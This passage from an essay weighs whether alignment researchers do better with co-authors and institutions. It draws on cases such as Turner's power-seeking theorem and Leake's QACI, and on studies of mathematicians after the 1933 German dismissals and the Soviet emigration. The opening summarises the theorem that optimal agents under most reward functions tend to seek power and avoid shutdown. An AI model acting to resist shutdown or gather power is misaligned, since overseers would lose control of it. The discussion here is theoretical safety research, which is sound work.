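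These figures depend on how likely one thinks each reward function is. Someone who assumes the agent is rewarded only for being in the dead end will calculate that the dead end gives it the most power. Turner and his co-authors avoid this dependence with a symmetry argument. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of two, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the final states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right. Their general theorem is that when the options on one side contain a copy of those on the other, the side with more options is better under most reward functions. In many environments, that is the side where the agent avoids shutdown.

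The theorem covers only agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left systems that learn from experience for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops this assumption of optimality and extends the result to any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

Turner's work on power-seeking is weaker evidence about the effect of joining a group than it first seems. He posted about the subject in 2019, and the paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with five authors from three universities. But the first version of the paper also dates from 2019, so there was little or no solo period to compare with the joint one. The author list also doesn't show who proved what. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, where one of his co-authors, Prasad Tadepalli, also worked,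 and a doctoral programme gives a student an adviser and regular criticism even if the student publishes alone.

### A joint proposal that stayed unfinished

Tamsin Leake also found a collaborator, but their mathematics remained unsettled. Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), would give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. Roughly, it starts from a real occasion on which someone received a file containing a question and later saved a file containing an answer. The goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. In that hypothetical case, the person could use the time between receiving the question and saving the answer to work out what the AI should do.

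Making this exact requires a rule for finding the two files within a complete mathematical description of the universe. Leake's index of posts, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, has a separate heading for this "blob location problem". An eight-bit file would match about one in every 256 stretches of random data, so the rule has to exclude accidental matches. A long file avoids accidental matches, but the rule may also find backup copies of it.

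Leake had written *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* in the first person, as a set of current thoughts. It already has symbols for questions, answers and their counterfactual versions. It also puts off some of the hardest problems, such as choosing a decision theory, in the hope that the imagined person could solve them. In May 2023 carado (2023), in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, described QACI as the best candidate for a formal goal at Orthogonal, a new research organization. (Leake posted under the name carado.)

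Leake and Julia Persson presented the fuller version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, a post that a third person helped put together. They build the definition from the bottom up, but call it their current formalization and say only that they believe it has "most critical details filled in". Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives more of the reasoning behind the same plan, as a conversation between cartoon characters.

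The joint version is more exact than the sketch, so Persson may well have helped. The pair were trying to specify a goal, so a complete definition would have been a success even without a theorem, but by their own account they had not yet completed the definition. Their task was also much larger than Holtman's, because they had to define a particular person's answer inside a model of the whole universe, while he could study a factory and a button. A third or fourth collaborator would have faced the same difficulty.

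### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by who wrote the work and how precise it became. The positions come from the papers and posts, which mostly omit the authors' training.

| | Precise result | No settled result |
|---|---|---|
| **One author** | Holtman, 2019–2020, no employer named: proof of corrigibility under three conditions. Garrabrant, 2021, MIRI: theorem linking histories to independence. Eisenstat, 2025, MIRI on an earlier paper: mathematical theory of condensation | Leake, before the joint version: first-person sketch of QACI. Wentworth, until 2023, independent: unproved claims about redundant information |
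| **Joined by others** | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2024, MIRI and universities: new proof, stronger theorem, link to causal graphs. Turner and colleagues, 2019–2021, three universities: theorem on power-seeking | Leake and Persson, about 2023, Orthogonal: definition with most critical details in place |

Both rows include precise results, so one person can formalize an alignment idea alone. QACI suggests that having a co-author does not guarantee a theorem. It is still plausible that working alone makes formalization slower or less likely.

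Institutions may matter more than co-authors. Of the people in the table with precise results, only Holtman had no visible institutional support. The others had colleagues who could question their definitions, and salaries or stipends that let them spend years on one theory. Colleagues may therefore do much of what co-authors do without being listed on the paper, as Eisenstat did in 2021. But MIRI and doctoral programmes also choose people who look capable of proving theorems, so these authors might have done well anywhere. One successful independent researcher is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

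Differences in how well others had already defined the problem explain the pattern in the table about as well as whether people worked alone or together. Holtman started with five written requirements and a proof that earlier designs had failed. Turner could use a standard model of decision-making, and Garrabrant had Pearl's theory to depart from. Leake, by contrast, had to define nearly everything. Holtman's isolation may have mattered less because a group of four had already chosen many of the definitions.

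### The agendas that nobody wrote up

The box for solo work without a settled result is probably missing many names. Someone who spends a year on an idea, gets nowhere and takes another job has little reason to write a post about it. Groups that fail are easier to find because they tend to have announcements, websites and former members, but their records also have gaps. Orthogonal, for example, published its research on its website but discussed it on a chat server, where outsiders can't easily reconstruct who changed which definition.

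A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people try to formalize an idea alone and 10 succeed, while 20 groups try and 8 succeed. The success rate is 10% for people working alone and 40% for groups. Suppose also that all the successes leave a record, but only 5 of the 90 solo failures and 6 of the 12 group failures do. Someone who looks at the records will find 15 solo projects, of which 67% succeeded, and 14 group projects, of which 57% did, so working alone will look slightly better.

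Collaborators tend to join promising projects, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how large either bias is in this field, so we can't assume they cancel out. The choice of cases is another problem, since people know about Holtman's and Garrabrant's work largely because it succeeded.

A fairer comparison would start with a list made before the results were known. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants would be a natural choice, because the fund had to describe each project when it paid for it. Someone could take all the mathematical projects from a few early years, ask each recipient what became of the work and who helped, and count the projects that ended without a paper or a post.

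## What statistical studies of mathematicians and scientists show about co-authors and peers

Economists can study collaboration without tracking down forgotten projects. They find events that separated researchers for reasons unrelated to how the work was going, and compare people who lost someone with people who didn't. This greatly reduces the bias from collaborators joining promising work. The Nazi dismissals of 1933 and the emigration that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union both separated many mathematicians. The effects differed greatly depending on whether people lost teachers, co-authors, department colleagues or rivals in the same field.

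### Doctoral students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors made up 18% of the total but had produced 47% of the output when each paper is weighted by its later citations.

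Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to study all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations that their papers from 1925 to 1932 eventually received, divided by eight, the number of years, and averaged the scores within each department. A departure could therefore lower or raise a department's average. If three professors score 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4. It falls to 1.5 if the professor who scored 9 leaves, and rises to 5.5 if the one who scored 1 leaves. In 1933, Göttingen's average collapsed, while Aachen's rose, although it lost three of its seven professors.

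Waldinger then compared the change in students' results at each department with the change elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effect of any advantage that stayed constant, such as Göttingen's long-standing ability to attract strong students. It assumes that the affected departments would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

Improving a department by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ, made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. These effects were large, since on average only 24% published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. The same improvement added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11. The direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size, because there were only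 33 departments and the worst losses were concentrated in a few of them. The data also leave out students who quit before finishing, so they may understate the harm.

Most of the dismissed professors left the country quickly and could hardly supervise from abroad, so their students may have suffered from losing someone to suggest problems, teach techniques and read drafts. The students also lost a famous name on their letters of recommendation, which may partly explain the effect on their careers. Times Higher Education reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most, which fits any of these explanations.

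*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) found a similar pattern in physics. Kikuchi and Nakajima used the arrival and departure of professors at one leading graduate programme to separate the effect of teaching from students' choice of adviser. A professor who was better by one standard deviation raised the growth of a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. Teachers therefore seem to matter a great deal to people learning to do research, even those already good enough to enter a strong programme.

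### Professors who lost colleagues and co-authors

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs did not become less productive after their department colleagues were dismissed. In a 2008 draft of the paper, neither the number nor the quality of the dismissed colleagues had a significant effect. He also found no effect when he looked only at colleagues with the same specialty in the same department, such as theoretical physicists.

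This is hard to reconcile with Thurston's account of how much mathematicians learn by asking people nearby, but he was describing a new graduate student. These were qualified researchers who discussed research by letter with colleagues elsewhere and could get much of what they needed from them. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* gives this as the likely explanation. The quality of the department matters to doctoral students, who do not yet have a professional network outside it, but professors depend more on their co-authors.

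The 2008 draft estimates that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a typical scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The whole effect came from co-authors who had worked with the scientist within the previous four years. When the lost co-author was especially good, the scientist's output of papers written without them also fell, so the loss of joint papers does not explain the whole decline.

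Waldinger could not do the same calculation for mathematics because mathematicians had too few co-authors. Only about 11% of their papers in leading journals were joint work, compared with 33% in physics and 76% in chemistry, and only 3% had a co-author from the same department. They were nevertheless one of the strongest mathematical communities in history. They had doctorates and published in refereed journals, so even those who wrote alone had expertise and some outside checking. Their record is good evidence that a mathematician with both can do precise work without a co-author.

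### Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, used the Soviet emigration to compare the effects of losing different kinds of peers in mathematics. From American Mathematical Society publication records, they identified 12,224 mathematicians who had been active in the Soviet Union, of whom 1,051 moved abroad. They followed the other 11,173 from 1982 to 2008 and calculated, for each one, the share of each of three groups that had left: people working in the same fields, people at the same institution, and former co-authors.

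A direct comparison would mislead, because the emigrants were unusually good. In the ten years to 1991 they averaged 12.8 papers, about twice as many as those who stayed. Someone whose co-authors received job offers from the West was probably also better than average, and might have done well in the 1990s with or without those co-authors.

Borjas and Doran dealt with this by comparing Jewish mathematicians, who had extra reasons to leave because they faced discrimination at home and Israel offered them citizenship, with the others. They matched surnames against an encyclopedia of prominent Russian Jews and found that 17.4% of mathematicians with a matching name emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. They then predicted each person's losses from the share of Jewish surnames among that person's peers, and used only the predicted part of the losses to estimate the effect on output. The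 method works if Jewish peers affected someone's later output only by being more likely to leave. This assumption is plausible because almost nobody foresaw the collapse when choosing a field or a co-author, but it can't be fully tested.

The table gives their estimates of how a person's yearly output changed when a tenth of a group left. Average output before 1992 was 0.8 papers a year. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

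| Who left | Change in papers per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people in the same fields | +0.056 | −0.001 to +0.114 |
| 10% of people at the same institution | +0.043 | −0.028 to +0.115 |
| 10% of co-authors, all mathematicians | −0.006 | −0.040 to +0.028 |
| 10% of co-authors, for the 5% of mathematicians with the best co-authors | −0.064 | −0.101 to −0.027 |

Losing co-authors had no detectable effect on the average mathematician's output. Borjas and Doran describe one version of this result as a "precisely estimated 0", but it is precise only for small losses. A mathematician who loses their only co-author has lost 100% of them, so the range of possible effects is ten times as wide as for a 10% loss. It runs from 0.40 fewer papers a year to 0.28 more, or from losing half the average output to gaining a third. The result therefore doesn't show that losing an only co-author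 has no effect.

The result is clearer for people with the best co-authors. Losing one-tenth of those co-authors reduced their output by 0.064 papers a year, about 8% of the average, and the range excludes zero. Even when Borjas and Doran left out everything written with future emigrants, output fell by 0.043 papers a year. This resembles Waldinger's finding for physics and chemistry, and suggests that good collaborators also help with projects they don't co-author. Borjas and Doran think the people left behind missed regular discussions and the chance to try out new ideas in conversation.

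Borjas and Doran's study doesn't show whether people missed those co-authors' expertise, their company or their checking. Borjas and Doran ranked the co-authors by how much they published over their lifetimes, compared with others in the same fields. A very productive mathematician may know more techniques, choose better problems or work harder, and may or may not be good at finding errors.

### How losing rivals can help

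The field result in the table is positive, though its range just includes zero. The evidence is much stronger when Borjas and Doran count only papers in top journals, where mathematicians published about 0.053 more papers a year when a tenth of the people in their fields left (range 0.039 to 0.068). People in the same field may learn from each other, but they also compete for jobs, students and space in journals. Soviet researchers often had to wait years for someone in a research post to retire, and the emigration suddenly opened many of these posts.

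A simple version of their model shows how both forces can operate at once. Let m be the percentage change in the number of mathematicians. Let φ be the percentage by which total output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and let s be the share of output that comes from resources such as posts and computers. In the short run, when resources are fixed, the amount that one more mathematician can produce changes by

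(φ − s) · m.

In the long run, universities adjust the number of posts to the number of people, and the change in each person's productivity is φ · m. Suppose, with made-up values, that 10% of mathematicians leave, φ is 0.2 and s is 0.3. Each remaining person is at first 1% more productive, because they have more resources, and later 2% less productive, because fewer people are producing ideas. The study did not estimate φ separately. A study covering only the first few years could therefore find that colleagues reduce each other's productivity, even in a field where losing them will eventually lower it.

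The United States, by contrast, received an influx of Soviet mathematicians. Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Americans whose research overlapped with that of the newcomers became less productive. These Americans were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' work made up for the decline in American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown greatly.

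If American departments had a fixed number of posts, some of the lost output came from people losing jobs they would otherwise have had. That loss is little evidence about whether a newcomer could have helped with a proof. Estimates of how peers affect output therefore combine the effects of intellectual help and competition, and the competition may hide the benefit of the help.

### Deaths of star scientists and the growth of teams

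Deaths test the effect of losing a collaborator more cleanly than politics in one respect, because the collaborator didn't leave for a better job. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied unexpected deaths among star life scientists. According to Borjas and Doran, the stars' co-authors became less productive afterwards. Waldinger reports that an earlier version of the study found larger declines after the deaths of more prolific scientists. It made no difference whether co-authors had worked in the same place as the star.

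In the earlier version, the decline was no larger for recent co-authors than for people who had worked with the star long before, whereas in Waldinger's study of Germany, only recent co-authors had a decline. The German result makes sense if the benefit comes mainly from unfinished joint projects, but old co-authors should suffer too if a star keeps giving advice and introductions for decades. Old co-authors in the life sciences may also have more to lose than those in mathematics, because life scientists depend on laboratories and large grants.

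Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), whom Waldinger cites, showed that the number of authors on scientific papers has risen sharply since 1955. This would be expected if specialists increasingly need each other, but it doesn't show that an extra author makes any given paper better. Papers could also have more authors because communication is easier or because researchers give credit more generously.

### Why papers and citations are poor measures of precision

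These studies counted papers, citations and careers, but none measured whether people were turning vague ideas into exact ones. A collaborator who improves the mathematics can reduce the number of papers. For example, if 100 papers each have a 40-step proof like the one in the earlier calculation, about 33 contain an error. If a checker catches 60% of the faulty proofs and the authors withdraw those papers, about 80 are left. The number with sound proofs is still about 67, but productivity measured by paper count has fallen by 20%.

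A false theorem can also add to a researcher's publication count. The false proof about natural latents led to a partial repair and an article about the flaw. Someone counting publications would see three contributions, but not that the first was wrong or that the original conjecture was still open. And a researcher who spends two years finding the right definition would seem to have done nothing until the results appeared.

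Citations give some sense of whether other people found a result useful, but they have similar problems. People can cite a theorem for years without checking its proof, and some cite a false one to correct it. Citations are also rare in these data, so for most people a citation count can't show how careful they were. About 70% of the German doctoral students never received a citation in the mathematics journals that Waldinger searched. More than half the Soviet mathematicians who stayed had none in either period, partly because the database counted only citations made after 2000 in a limited set of journals.

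The records also contain mistakes. The database Waldinger used lists authors by surname and first initial, so he sometimes had to guess from the journal's subject which of two professors had written a paper. The scanning software had also misspelled many names. Such errors mostly make the estimates less precise, but they would be a serious problem for anyone trying to judge an individual.

A direct test would need a random sample of proofs by single authors and by groups, and reviewers who don't know which are which. The reviewers would record each error and whether it made the theorem false or only the proof incomplete. Proofs by groups may be longer or harder, so the reviewers would also have to compare papers of similar length and difficulty. The dismissal and emigration studies can't replace this test. Ralph Boas, an editor, remarked that perhaps half of published proofs were wrong, but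 that was his impression, and he didn't distinguish papers by their number of authors.

### What applies to researchers without a department

The German and Soviet researchers all began inside institutions. A doctoral student in a department that had lost its best professors still had other professors, a library and fellow students. Waldinger compared better departments with worse ones, so applying his estimates to someone who has never had a department is a large extrapolation. The harm could be greater than he estimated, since the first competent teacher may matter more than the tenth.

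The result for doctoral students is probably the most relevant to newcomers in alignment, because someone without research training resembles a student more than a professor. Such a newcomer is likely to gain more from a good supervisor than from other beginners. But a short fellowship provides much less supervision than those students received. They usually took courses for four or five years and then spent about three years on a dissertation, whereas MATS and Dovetail programmes run for ten weeks. The German results can't show whether ten weeks of supervision brings a small part of the benefit or almost none.

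For a founder who can already prove theorems, the results for co-authors are a better guide. They suggest that an exceptional collaborator makes a substantial difference and an average one may not. But all these studies measured the effect of losing a co-author, and gaining one may not have the opposite effect. A departure can wreck a half-finished project that both people understood, while a newcomer has to learn the agenda before being of much use. Waldinger's finding that only recent co-authors mattered makes it more likely that part of the loss came from disrupted projects. If so, his estimates of 12.5% and 16.5% overstate what a scientist would gain from a new partner in the first year or two.

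On the other hand, the Soviet estimates may understate the harm of losing a co-author in alignment. When a Soviet co-author left, the person who stayed also had one fewer competitor for scarce posts, which could have offset some of the harm. Independent researchers don't compete with their colleagues for posts. They do compete for grants, and more so now that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, but two people on one project can apply together.

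The benefit from losing rivals seems least likely to carry over to alignment. Soviet mathematics had thousands of people in 63 fields and a limited number of posts, whereas alignment agendas like Wentworth's and Kosoy's have more open problems than people to work on them. The people who improved the natural latents theorem in 2026 built on each other's proofs. This is only one case, but it shows little sign of crowding.

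The evidence is less clear on whether alignment researchers should work in the same building. The German professors did not become less productive when they lost local colleagues, and Waldinger expected such colleagues to matter even less today because communication and travel are much cheaper. He thought the same change might make distant co-authors more valuable. This is mild evidence against Resolution's reason for bringing its researchers together in Berkeley, at least for those who already have a network. However, Borjas and Doran found that in the 1990s, joint work fell much more sharply among Soviet co-authors separated by emigration than among pairs who both stayed. Emigrants also had new jobs and colleagues, so distance may not have been the only cause. Researchers today can also share screens and proof files from anywhere.
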